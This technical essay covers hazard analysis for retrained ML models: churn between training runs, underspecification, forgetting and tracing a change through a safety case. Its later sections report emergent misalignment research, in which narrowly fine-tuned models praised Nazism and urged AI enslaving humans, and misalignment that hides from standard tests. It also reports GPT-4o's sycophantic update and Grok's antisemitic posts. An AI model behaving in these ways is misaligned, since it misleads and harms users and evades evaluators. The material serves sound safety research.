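# Hazard analysis of software updates and retraining: showing whether a retrained model is safer than its predecessor

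## What is compared when a model is updated

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that examines how a system could harm people, how often and how badly. Engineers do it before a system enters service and again whenever the system changes. When ordinary software changes, a reviewer can read the edited lines. Retraining a machine-learning model, on more data or with other settings, shifts a very large number of internal parameters (its weights) at once and leaves no edited lines to read.

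In this section, the old version is the model in service, and the new version is the retrained or modified model proposed to replace it. The new version usually scores better on average, since otherwise nobody would propose it. It may still be less safe, because an average can rise while the model gets worse in the few situations that put people in danger. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act on the physical world through learned models, sets the rule that no update should enter service merely because it improves average benchmark performance.

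### A vehicle on a factory floor

*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) studies camera-based emergency braking on an automated guided vehicle, a driverless carrier that moves goods around a factory. The running example is an invented vehicle of the same kind.

A factory vehicle carries parts along corridors where people also walk. A neural network searches each image from the vehicle's forward-facing camera for people and gives every candidate a score. If the score passes a set threshold and the person is in the vehicle's path, the vehicle brakes. Ordinary software resizes the images before they reach the network and turns its detections into brake commands. The old version of the network has been running for some time. The factory's engineers have now collected and labelled new images from the floor and trained a new version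 on the enlarged set. The new version performs better on average but not in every case, and someone has to decide whether to install it.

### What can change

Retraining is only one kind of update. The training data may grow or shrink. The labels may change while the images stay the same, for instance when annotators start marking people half hidden behind a pallet. The training code may change, even if only in the random seed or a library version. Engineers may also change the weights directly, by fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) or by compressing the network to fit a smaller chip.

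Other changes leave the weights as they are. Raising the vehicle's detection threshold makes it brake less often for shadows but miss more people. In a chatbot, the comparable change is often to the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The surrounding software can also change, as can the operating conditions: the places, users, inputs and tasks the system is meant for, and how often each occurs. Cheng and colleagues point out that factories differ in corridor width and vehicles differ in speed, so the safety argument for a network in one factory may not hold in another. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds recalibrated sensors, new payloads, firmware updates and network changes to the list, and warns that a safety claim can stop being valid without any obvious failure.

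A version number records few of these changes. The clearest recent illustration comes from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about a programming assistant that users felt had become worse in March and April 2026. Three changes turned out to be responsible:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to cut waiting times.
- On March 26 it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful.
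- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers.

The product's release numbers advanced during these changes, but the models kept their names, including Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The caching bug passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss from the system prompt line, and only a broader set of evaluations, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop. Each change reached a different share of the traffic on a different schedule, so the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. This was a loss of quality, and Anthropic did not report that anyone came to harm, but the same mechanism could hide a safety problem.

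A model can also change while its name stays the same. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to roll it back three days later. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. Testing changes one at a time could miss such an effect. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and the company blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt rather than the underlying model, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

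So the comparison has to cover two complete configurations, each in its operating conditions. Two files of weights are not enough.

### Hazard, risk and safety case

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a vehicle not braking for a person in its path. Severity is how bad the harm is. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition comes from the *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), which STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, wrote for automated road vehicles.

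The comparison has to cover the whole system because an error by the model does not always create a hazard. If the network misses a person in one image and finds them in the next, the vehicle may still stop in time. A harmless error can also become dangerous with no change to the network. For example, a safety argument may claim that a false alarm, where the vehicle brakes for an object that does not exist, only delays the vehicle. Cheng and colleagues write this claim out in logic and show that it assumes whatever follows the vehicle keeps at least its own braking distance, and therefore cannot hit the vehicle from behind. On a floor where carriers follow one another more closely, that assumption is false and every false alarm creates a hazard.

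For systems that must act when something happens, engineers measure reliability by the probability of failure on demand. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, define it as the probability that the system fails on a random demand from its environment. Their example is a protection system that should shut down a nuclear reactor when a sensor detects a dangerous temperature. For the factory vehicle a demand is a person entering its path, and a failure is not braking in time. If *d* is the number of demands per hour and *p* the probability of failure on demand, the hazard arises at the rate

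*r* = *d* × *p*.

If twice as many people are in the corridor, the rate of missed detections doubles, even if the network is exactly as good as before. False alarms can occur when no one is there, so engineers count them directly, per hour or per kilometre.

Total risk is the sum over all hazards of rate times severity:

*R* = *r*₁*s*₁ + *r*₂*s*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*s*ₙ.

Here *s* is the average harm each time the hazard arises, counting occasions when nobody is hurt as zero. The formula is simple but hard to fill in. The worst hazards are rare, so estimating their rates takes long observation. Assigning severities requires judging how many bruises are as bad as one broken leg. The sum also omits any hazard that nobody has thought of.

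A safety case organizes this material into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated operating conditions. Cheng and colleagues draw theirs as a tree. The top claim is that the network's errors are not a credible source of harm. Narrower claims sit below it, and the tips are the test results and assumptions on which all the claims depend. An update can invalidate some of those results and assumptions. The old safety case may then look intact even though some of its claims are no longer supported.

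### Three meanings of "safer"

People who say that a new version is safer may mean any of three things.

Assessors who call a retrained model safer may mean that its total risk, the sum *R*, is lower than the old version's. They may instead mean that no single hazard got worse by more than a set margin. This non-inferiority margin is the largest loss on a measure that the assessors will accept, and they fix it before they see any results. Or they may mean that the new version meets an absolute requirement, such as a ceiling on the rate of each hazard, whatever the old version did.

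A driverless shuttle bus with two hazards shows how these differ. It can brake too late for a pedestrian, or brake hard for no reason and throw a standing passenger to the floor. Suppose late braking does ten times as much harm on average, so the severities are 10 and 1. The margins are 0.5 for late braking and 3 for false braking, and the ceilings are 5 and 25. All numbers are invented, and the rates are per million kilometres.

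| | Old version | Update A | Update B | Update C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late braking (pedestrians) | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| False braking (passengers) | 20 | 30 | 22 | 24 |
| Total risk | 60 | 50 | 66 | 73 |
| Lower total risk? | | yes | no | no |
| Every hazard within its margin? | | no | yes | no |
| Every hazard under its ceiling? | yes | no | yes | yes |

Update A halves the danger to pedestrians and lowers total risk from 60 to 50, but it increases passenger falls by half, which exceeds both the margin and the ceiling for false braking. Update B makes both hazards slightly worse. Each increase is small enough to pass, but total risk rises. Update C is worse than the old version on every measure, by more than the margins allow, but it still meets the absolute requirement because the old version met it with room to spare. Conversely, if the old version was above a ceiling, a new version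 can improve on every hazard and still be unacceptable.

Update A is hard to judge because it shifts risk from pedestrians to passengers. Pedestrians' risk falls from 40 units to 20, while passengers' risk rises from 20 to 30. The total falls from 60 to 50, but it doesn't show this shift, and it depends on how falls are weighted against collisions. If a passenger's fall counts 3 instead of 1, perhaps because many passengers are elderly, the total instead rises from 100 to 110. The two versions have equal totals at a weight of 2. Anyone who accepts Update A because total risk fell has therefore taken a position on how much a fall matters compared with a collision, and on whether passengers should bear more risk so that pedestrians bear less.

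A strict rule for each hazard would also do harm by keeping Update A off the road, since pedestrians whom the update would have spared would still be struck. None of the three meanings is neutral, which is a good reason to choose one before the results come in. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the meaning that the new version happens to satisfy.

### "Not worse than what exists" in law

Regulators have long compared replacements with what is already in use. Article 3 of France's *Décret n° 2017-439* (2017), on local freight railways, requires the overall level of safety after a system is introduced or modified to be at least equivalent to that of existing systems doing comparable work. French engineers call this principle GAME, for *globalement au moins équivalent* ("globally at least equivalent").

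Safety is compared globally, but the authorities limit how far a reduction in one risk can offset an increase in another. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), the guide for metros, trams and similar lines, does not let gains on individual risks, such as a train striking a pedestrian, offset a shortfall on collective ones, such as derailment or fire. The legal text behind the guide covers the safety of users, operating staff and third parties. For automated road transport, STRMTG requires the demonstration at the level of the whole system even if only one component has changed. It also refuses to accept an existing system with an unsatisfactory safety record as the reference, which adds an element of absolute safety to an otherwise relative standard.

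The American counterpart covers medical devices. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Premarket Notification*, the route for devices that do not need full premarket approval, a manufacturer must show that a device is "as safe and effective, that is, substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010) gives the criteria. The new device must have the same intended use as the older one, and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no new questions of safety and effectiveness. If the characteristics differ, the manufacturer must also demonstrate that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the older one.

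Littlewood and colleagues group both standards under the phrase "not worse than the existing system" and remark that, to their surprise, nobody seemed to have defined the idea mathematically. They define it as the assessor's confidence that the new system's probability of failure on demand is no higher than the old one's. The shuttle table leaves out this confidence because it shows true rates. An assessor never sees the true rates and has to judge from test results and service records how confident to be that the new version is no worse.

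### The order of work

For the factory vehicle, engineers first record exactly what differs between the two versions. They then carry out an impact analysis, tracing each difference through the safety case to find evidence that no longer holds. They redo the hazard analysis because the new version may introduce new hazards. Next, they run both versions on the same cases and look for people whom the old version detected and the new one misses. They may also examine the internals of the two networks. They then decide how much testing is enough to rule out an increase in a rare hazard, and how far the old version's service record counts as evidence for the new one. The update then goes for approval, and where retraining is routine, the approval process must handle a series of updates. Finally, the factory installs the new version on a few vehicles and keeps the old one ready in case it needs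 to revert.

Retraining a learned model on a few new images can change what it does with images quite unlike them. Engineers therefore cannot shorten the comparison by checking only the situations shown in the new images, as those used to ordinary software might hope to.

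## Why a small change in training data can change behaviour elsewhere

### Shared weights

In ordinary software, editing the function that computes braking distance doesn't affect the function that resizes images unless the two share code or data. A neural network isn't divided into separate functions like this. Each output depends on most of the weights, and training adjusts most of the weights after every batch of examples. If the factory adds pictures of workers crouching behind pallets, training adjusts the weights to give crouching workers higher scores. This can also change the score for someone walking under a dim lamp at the far end of the corridor, because the same weights produce it.

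A little calculus shows how the effect travels. Let *f*(*b*) be the score that the network gives to an image *b*, and let *ℓ*(*a*) be its error on a training image *a*. One training step on *a* moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces *ℓ*(*a*). To a first approximation, the score of the other image then changes by

Δ*f*(*b*) ≈ −*η* ∇*f*(*b*) · ∇*ℓ*(*a*).

Here *η* is the step size, ∇*f*(*b*) lists how strongly the score of *b* responds to each weight, and ∇*ℓ*(*a*) lists how strongly the error on *a* responds to each weight. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a toy network with two weights, the lists might be (2, −1) for *b* and (−1, −3) for *a*. With a step size of 0.01, the error on *a* falls by 0.1, as intended, but the score of *b* also falls by 0.01. If *b* shows a person and scored 0.505 before the update, just above a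 braking threshold of 0.5, the vehicle no longer brakes for that person.

The score of *b* stays the same only if the products happen to cancel, which is very unlikely with millions of shared weights. Engineers who maintain such systems say "changing anything changes everything", and they apply this to more than training examples. If the values of one input shift, retraining may change how much the model relies on all the others. Adding or removing an input, or altering a training setting, may have the same effect.

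The saying is an exaggeration if taken literally, because most scores are far from any threshold and a small shift does not change the decision. But engineers cannot show that a change leaves any given part of the network unaffected, so they cannot skip the tests for that part.

### The same data, trained twice

Some of the difference between two versions has nothing to do with the new data. Churn is the share of inputs on which two versions give different outputs, whether or not either is right:

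churn = Pr[ output of old version ≠ output of new version ].

In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) measured how much predictions differed between networks that had the same design, data and settings and differed only in the randomness of training. They trained ten networks on each of several image collections, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures of 10 and 100 kinds of object, and ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

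| | Accuracy | Churn, all test images | Churn, correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% |

Accuracy varied little between runs (the standard deviation on ImageNet was 0.11 points), but two runs gave different answers for about one image in seven. Accuracy sets only a loose limit on this disagreement, called churn. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so churn cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two versions that are each wrong on 4% of images could therefore disagree on anywhere from 0% to 8% of them.

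Training starts from random weights, takes the examples in random order and often flips or crops the images at random. Bhojanapalli and colleagues switched off these sources of randomness one at a time in a smaller network, whose ordinary churn on CIFAR-10 was about 8%. On a conventional processor, fixing both the starting weights and the order of the data reduced churn to exactly zero. On a graphics processor, the usual hardware for this work, churn was still 3.7% with both fixed. Graphics processors run many additions in parallel, in an order that can vary, and rounding then makes the sums differ in the last digits.

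Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a network twice under identical conditions, except that in the second run they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can store. After three passes through the data, the two networks' accuracies differed by more than ten percentage points. Both eventually reached about 90%, but they followed different paths during training and ended with different weights. Over many repetitions, this one-bit change produced nearly as much variability as all the other sources of randomness together, and runs that differed in all of those sources disagreed on 10.7% of test images. A small language model behaved the same way, with 17.4% disagreement. Linear models don't have this instability, because their training has a single best solution and always reaches it.

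Variation between training runs gives the factory a baseline for every later comparison. Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 6% of the test images. That figure means little until the engineers have retrained the old version on its original data several times, with different random seeds, and measured how often those runs disagree with each other. If they already disagree on 5% of the images, most of the 6% would have appeared without the new pictures. If they disagree on 1%, the new pictures probably caused most of the disagreement. The baseline runs have to follow the same procedure as the real update. A new version that starts from the old version's weights will usually stay closer to it than one trained from scratch, so its baseline runs should start from the old weights too.

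A high baseline shows that the new data did not cause the disagreements, but they can still be harmful. The vehicle will behave differently on those images, and some of the differences will be negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

Engineers can lower churn by changing how they train the model. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained two networks side by side with a penalty for disagreement and kept one of them. Combined with a term that rewards confident predictions, this cut churn on ImageNet from 15.2% to 11.1% but doubled the computation needed for training. Rerunning the old training from a different random starting point doesn't reduce churn on average, since *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) proves that any two models drawn from the same randomized procedure have the same expected churn against a third.

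New data also adds its own randomness, because the engineers could just as easily have photographed the floor on other days. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) measures churn between models trained on different resamples of one dataset. Bagging, which averages models trained on different resamples, reduced this churn in every repetition, whereas averaging networks that differed only in their seeds did not reduce it consistently.

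### Equal scores, different behaviour

If everyone in the factory's training images wears a high-visibility vest, one network could learn to detect people by their shape and another by the colour of the vest. The two would score equally well on test images from the same floor, but only the first would detect a visitor without a vest. Neither the training data nor the test score favours one solution over the other, so which one the engineers get may depend on the random seed.

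D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on test data from the training conditions. They found that identically trained models failed in different ways once conditions changed. Misleading data, a more familiar problem, should by itself have made the models all fail in the same way, so the paper treats underspecification as a separate problem.

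Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of images. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar positions and settings, they disagreed on 51%. Part of that gap has more ordinary causes. The copies already disagreed on 24.5% of images in the ImageNet categories that also appear in ObjectNet, and their average accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, which leaves far more room for disagreement. The spread in accuracy is better evidence that copies that perform alike on the standard test can behave differently elsewhere. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracies was 0.1 percentage points on the standard test and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs. A copy's accuracy on the standard test was almost no help in predicting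 its accuracy on the pixelated versions.

Two medical examples are closer to a safety decision. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the final stage of training ten times for a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The ten versions performed alike on cameras that appeared in the training data. On a camera that did not appear there, their accuracy varied more than sampling error easily explains, and two versions that had been similarly calibrated now differed in how well their predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes. The researchers also retrained a classifier for skin conditions and compared the copies' accuracy by skin type. The variation between copies was consistent with chance for most types but looked more systematic for type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale (*p* = 0.03), a result they present as exploratory.

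Retraining can produce a different one of the equally good solutions. The old version may, by luck, have learned to detect people by their shape, and visitors without vests may have passed it safely for months. The new version can match it on every standard test but have learned to detect vests instead. Only images of people without vests would show the difference, so the test set has to cover the actual operating conditions, including those missing from the training images.

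### Forgetting and shifted class balance

When engineers continue training the old version on new images alone, nothing in that training penalizes worse performance on the old ones. The weights shift to fit the new images, and performance on older cases can collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, if the new images all come from a recently opened loading bay, the network may get worse in the corridors where it has been used for a year. Mixing old images into the new training set usually limits the damage, provided the mixture includes rare cases as well as common ones.

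A shift in class balance works differently, and arithmetic is enough to foresee it. A well-calibrated detector combines what it sees with how common people were in its training data:

odds of a person = (strength of the visual evidence) × (odds of a person in the training data).

Suppose 20% of the candidate regions in the old training set contained a person, which is odds of 1 to 4. A blurred shape that is four times as common among people as among objects then gets odds of 1 to 1, a score of 0.50. The engineers now add thousands of pictures of empty corridors to stop the vehicle braking for shadows, and the share of regions with people falls to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The same shape now gets odds of 4 to 9, a score of 0.31. With a braking threshold of 0.4, the old version brakes and the new one doesn't, although the engineers didn't add, remove or relabel any pictures of people. Average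 accuracy may well have risen, because empty corridors are common. Engineers can correct for this by lowering the threshold or by giving pictures of people more weight in training, but only if they notice that the balance has changed.

### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a large language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated conversations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks …*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. Each answer contained code with a security flaw that the answer did not mention. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. In conversations unrelated to code, it also recommended that AI enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice to people with ordinary questions. On eight selected open-ended questions,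 another copy of GPT-4o judged 20% of its answers misaligned, against 0% for the original model. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the share was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

They ran three controls:

- Fine-tuning on the same tasks with secure code did not produce it, so coding practice alone is not the cause.
- Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests produced a model that complied with them, without the broad change.
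- Fine-tuning on the same insecure code, with a user who openly asks for it (for a class on security, say), did not produce it either.

The last control is the most informative because the answers are identical and only the request differs. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's intent, as implied by the training text, matters more than the content of the answers. A reviewer who reads only the answers in a new dataset would miss that intent.

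Other groups have repeated the result with other data and models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports on sets of 6,000 questions in several fields, with answers that were correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong. Every set of wrong advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice, so people checking the training data may miss harmful examples. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares matched fine-tunes on secure and insecure code in four model families, including the recent Qwen3.5. Alignment fell after fine-tuning on insecure code in all four.

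These percentages are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the measured rate depends on the judge, the cut-off score and the choice of questions. A model that has only become less capable can also look misaligned. Models with similar overall rates can differ markedly in which behaviours changed, and one behaviour can change a lot even when the overall rate is low.

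Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the misalignment but finds it sensitive to seemingly trivial properties of the data. A few well-behaved examples at first appeared to undo it almost at once, but this was largely due to the length of the answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* calls the effect robust because new datasets induce it more consistently. The two positions are compatible if the effect is common but its size and persistence depend on surface details. That would make a safety reviewer's job harder, because a summary of a training set is unlikely to mention details such as the length of its answers.

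These results are less worrying for a company that adds a mostly sound dataset with a few bad answers in it. Nearly all the datasets in these experiments were harmful throughout, and most were at least partly synthetic. Betley and colleagues cite the finding that at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared. But a few bad examples can still do harm if someone has designed them to. A small and nearly constant number of malicious documents can be enough to plant an unwanted behaviour, even in a very large training set.

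An update meant to remove misaligned behaviour can instead hide it from standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers took a version of GPT-4o misaligned by training on insecure code and fine-tuned it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to 0.1%. When the researchers put a system prompt about coding before the same eight questions, the model still gave substantially misaligned answers to two of them. The second fine-tune had left some of the misalignment in conditions resembling the original training data.

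Narrow fine-tuning can also weaken a model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, even when the new data is harmless. Betley and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Qi and others on this effect, *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* Forgetting is a plausible explanation, because a dataset of ordinary requests, all answered helpfully, contains no refusals to maintain the habit. Refusal may also be unusually easy to disturb, since earlier work showed that shifting a model's internal activity along a single direction can turn it on or off.

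Weakened refusals and emergent misalignment require different tests. The models trained on insecure code still refused most explicitly harmful requests, so they would have passed a test made up of such requests. The models trained to comply with harmful requests would have failed that test but looked normal on the open-ended questions.

### The case that most of it is noise

Much of the churn described so far may be harmless. If retraining changes which images a network gets wrong but not how many, the vehicle is as safe after the update as before. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, makes a strong case that this usually happens.

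One researcher trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set, but this difference mostly didn't carry over to other images. When he split the 10,000 test images into two halves, the best quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. He then used a formula that removes the noise of a finite test set to estimate how much true accuracy, on an endless supply of similar images, varied between runs. The standard deviation was 0.033 points, and the figure for ImageNet was almost the same. Errors on different images were close to independent, as if each run tossed a separate weighted coin for every image.

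For yes-or-no tasks he also derived how much two test scores should differ by luck alone. If the average error rate is *e* and the test set has *n* images, then

variance of the test score between runs ≈ *e* / 2*n*.

The formula assumes that true accuracy barely varies between runs and that the runs are jointly calibrated, meaning that among images that 30% of the runs label "person", about 30% do show a person. For a person detector with a 4% error rate on 10,000 test images, the standard deviation of the measured error rate between runs is 0.14 percentage points, so chance can explain only very small differences. For 200 images from the loading bay with a 10% error rate, it is 1.6 points, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. A new version that looks three points better or worse in the loading bay may therefore differ from its predecessor only because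 of its random seed.

Jordan himself found two exceptions, unstable fine-tuning and a change in conditions. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same. True accuracy varied by 0.21 points for the smaller model and by 2.08 for the larger, so some seeds did produce better versions of the larger model than others. When he took networks trained on photographs and tested them on sketches of the same objects, the standard deviation of true accuracy rose from 0.034 to 0.257 points. That agrees with what D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated images and unfamiliar cameras.

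Jordan's argument therefore holds for average accuracy, after full and stable training, in conditions like those of the training data. A hazard analysis often has to examine cases outside those limits. Average accuracy can stay constant while errors move from blurred pallets to people in the vehicle's path, and rare cases, such as people lying on the floor, contribute too little to the average for a change in them to show. Jordan also notes that his reasoning assumes inputs are not concentrated in a few distinct examples, but on a factory floor they often are. If the new version misses a worker in a green jacket in front of a green rack, and he walks past that rack forty times a shift, the same failure occurs each time. Finally, Jordan's runs all used the same data, so even where his result holds, it covers only the baseline churn and not the effect of the new examples.

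### Predicting effects from the data

Influence estimates could help predict, before training, which behaviours a new dataset will change. They apply the reasoning behind the formula at the start of this section to a trained model, and approximate how its output on a chosen case would change if one training example were removed or given more weight. Adding up the estimates for all the new pictures would give a forecast for each test case. However, the approximation is good only for small changes in the weights, and the one-bit experiment shows that two training runs can drift far apart after a tiny difference. The method also cannot warn about a situation that nobody has listed as a case to check.

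*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that narrow fine-tuning would have such broad effects. The paper offers a partial explanation in hindsight. A model can learn to misbehave on the narrow task alone, but misbehaving generally is a more stable and efficient solution, so training tends to produce it.

The most encouraging results on predicting these changes come from measuring the old version's internal activity. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran each model on the planned training data before fine-tuning. They recorded the activity in a middle layer and averaged it to find the centre of the dataset, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that centre. After fine-tuning, the closer a prompt was to the centre, the more harmful the model's answer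 tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. For the same models before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that internal activity recorded before narrow fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores after it.

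The figure of −0.73 makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues report the layer that worked best, averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, and chose prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. More importantly, they knew that the training data was harmful. Distance indicates where a dataset's effect will be strongest, but not whether that effect will be bad.

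Their second experiment shows how much the format of training data can matter. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Code-style data had the weaker effect, and the change of format lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues had found a related effect in the format requested by questions, as their insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in the form of Python code. "Elsewhere" therefore has to mean far away in the model's internal representation, which may not match how people separate topics. Questions about medicine and investment, for example, can be close together because both ask for advice.

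Another approach is to screen training data for harmful content. Researchers can extract a "persona vector" by comparing a model's internal activity when it is instructed to be evil with its activity when it is instructed to be kind. They could then score new training examples by how strongly they point along that vector. This works only if different harmful datasets push the model in the same direction. Li and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing directions extracted from fine-tuned models. The directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The similarity between bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, about what two unrelated directions would give. When they tried to repair the model trained on bad medical advice by removing the insecure-code direction, misalignment increased. A screen built from examples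 of one kind of harm could therefore miss a dataset that causes another kind.

The factory vehicle's engineers could use these methods to decide where to test first. They could run the old version on the new pictures, find the groups of existing test images that lie closest to those pictures, and collect more test cases for those groups. The experiments above all used language models, so it is not known whether distance works as well for a camera network. Even in language models, distance alone did not predict how misalignment changed when Li and colleagues paraphrased a prompt or added random characters to it. A more detailed measure did, but they had to fit it to the answers of models they had already fine-tuned.

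## Recording the change and finding the safety evidence it invalidates

Engineers cannot yet reliably predict which behaviours a new dataset will change, so they start by describing the change itself in a change record. They then use the record for impact analysis, tracing the change to the requirements, tests, evidence and other components it may affect.

### The change record

Safety engineers have traditionally changed critical systems as little as possible and documented each change clearly so that others could check it. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi (2022) notes that machine learning instead encourages frequent further training, which leaves no documentation of the changes that could directly support verification. Engineers can document everything that went into producing the new weights, since reading the weights themselves would not provide the missing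 documentation.

Suppose the factory wants to run its vehicles on the night shift, when most of the lamps are off. The engineers photograph the floor at night, add 5,000 of these images to the training set and train a new version. Counting the images by slice (a defined subset, measured on its own) raises concerns that this description of the change does not. All numbers in the factory example are invented.

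| Training images | Old set | Added | Removed | Relabelled | New set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no person | 24,000 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 23,920 |
| Day, person beyond 5 m | 13,000 | 0 | 30 | 300 | 12,970 |
| Day, person within 5 m | 3,000 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 2,910 |
| Night, no person | 0 | 4,500 | 0 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Night, person beyond 5 m | 0 | 460 | 0 | 0 | 460 |
| Night, person within 5 m | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
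| Total | 40,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 300 | 44,800 |

The training set has grown by 12%, but the number of images showing people within five metres has fallen from 3,000 to 2,950. Most of the added night images show empty corridors. Someone also deleted 200 blurred daytime images, 90 of which showed people close to the camera, who blur easily because they cross the image quickly. The share of images with a person in them has fallen from 40% to 36.6%, which can by itself lower the scores of ambiguous shapes. A note reading "added 5,000 night images" would not have revealed these unplanned changes, so the engineers should compile the table by comparing the two datasets file by file and label by label.

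The rest of the record covers everything else that could make the two versions behave differently:

- **Code, settings and seeds.** This includes library versions, the hardware used for training and whether training started from the old weights. The engineers will need the same details for their baseline runs.
- **Intended effect.** The engineers word it so that a test can contradict it, for example "misses at most 5% of people within five metres in night lighting, and no more people than before by day".
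- **Operating conditions.** The light falls from 300 lux to 50, fewer people are about, and the carriers travel in convoys.
- **What stayed the same.** The camera, the resizing software, the braking threshold and the braking software have not changed.

In their safety-case templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) advise engineers to identify early in the process which evidence they will have to update, so that they can still adjust the plan if some of it will be hard to obtain. They also recommend weighing the risk of updating against the risk of leaving the system alone, since an old version with a known critical flaw may be more dangerous.

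### Tracing a change through ordinary software

In ordinary software, impact analysis follows links inside and outside the code. Tools list the functions that call an edited function or share data with it. A separate table connects each requirement to the functions that implement it and the tests that check it. Suppose the engineers change how long the vehicle's brakes stay on after a detection. The tools find two other functions that use this value, and the table connects those functions to three requirements, which eleven tests check. The engineers rerun those eleven tests and skip several hundred others.

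Such an analysis usually flags too much. In *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, Kokaly, Salay and colleagues describe their own earlier method as sound but not particularly precise, which meant unnecessary revision work for safety engineers. They present six techniques that narrow the result by using knowledge about the change, the notation of the safety case and the safety standard, and illustrate them on one automotive safety case. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) have since extended the idea to families of products in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*. Each element of the software has a label recording which products contain it. Their analysis uses these labels to work out for which products a change has made part of the safety case out of date, and they try it on a family of medical devices.

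These methods need parts that can change separately. A network's shared weights don't change separately, so a trace that starts from them leads to every output. That result is correct but doesn't remove any tests from the list. Bloomfield and colleagues treat this weak traceability as an objection that any safety case for a changed learned component has to answer. Their remedy is more testing, including regression tests, which look for things that worked in the old version and fail in the new one.

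Tracing is still useful for the code around the network. It also works at a larger scale, because requirements, datasets, test results and safety claims are separate items whose dependencies engineers can record.
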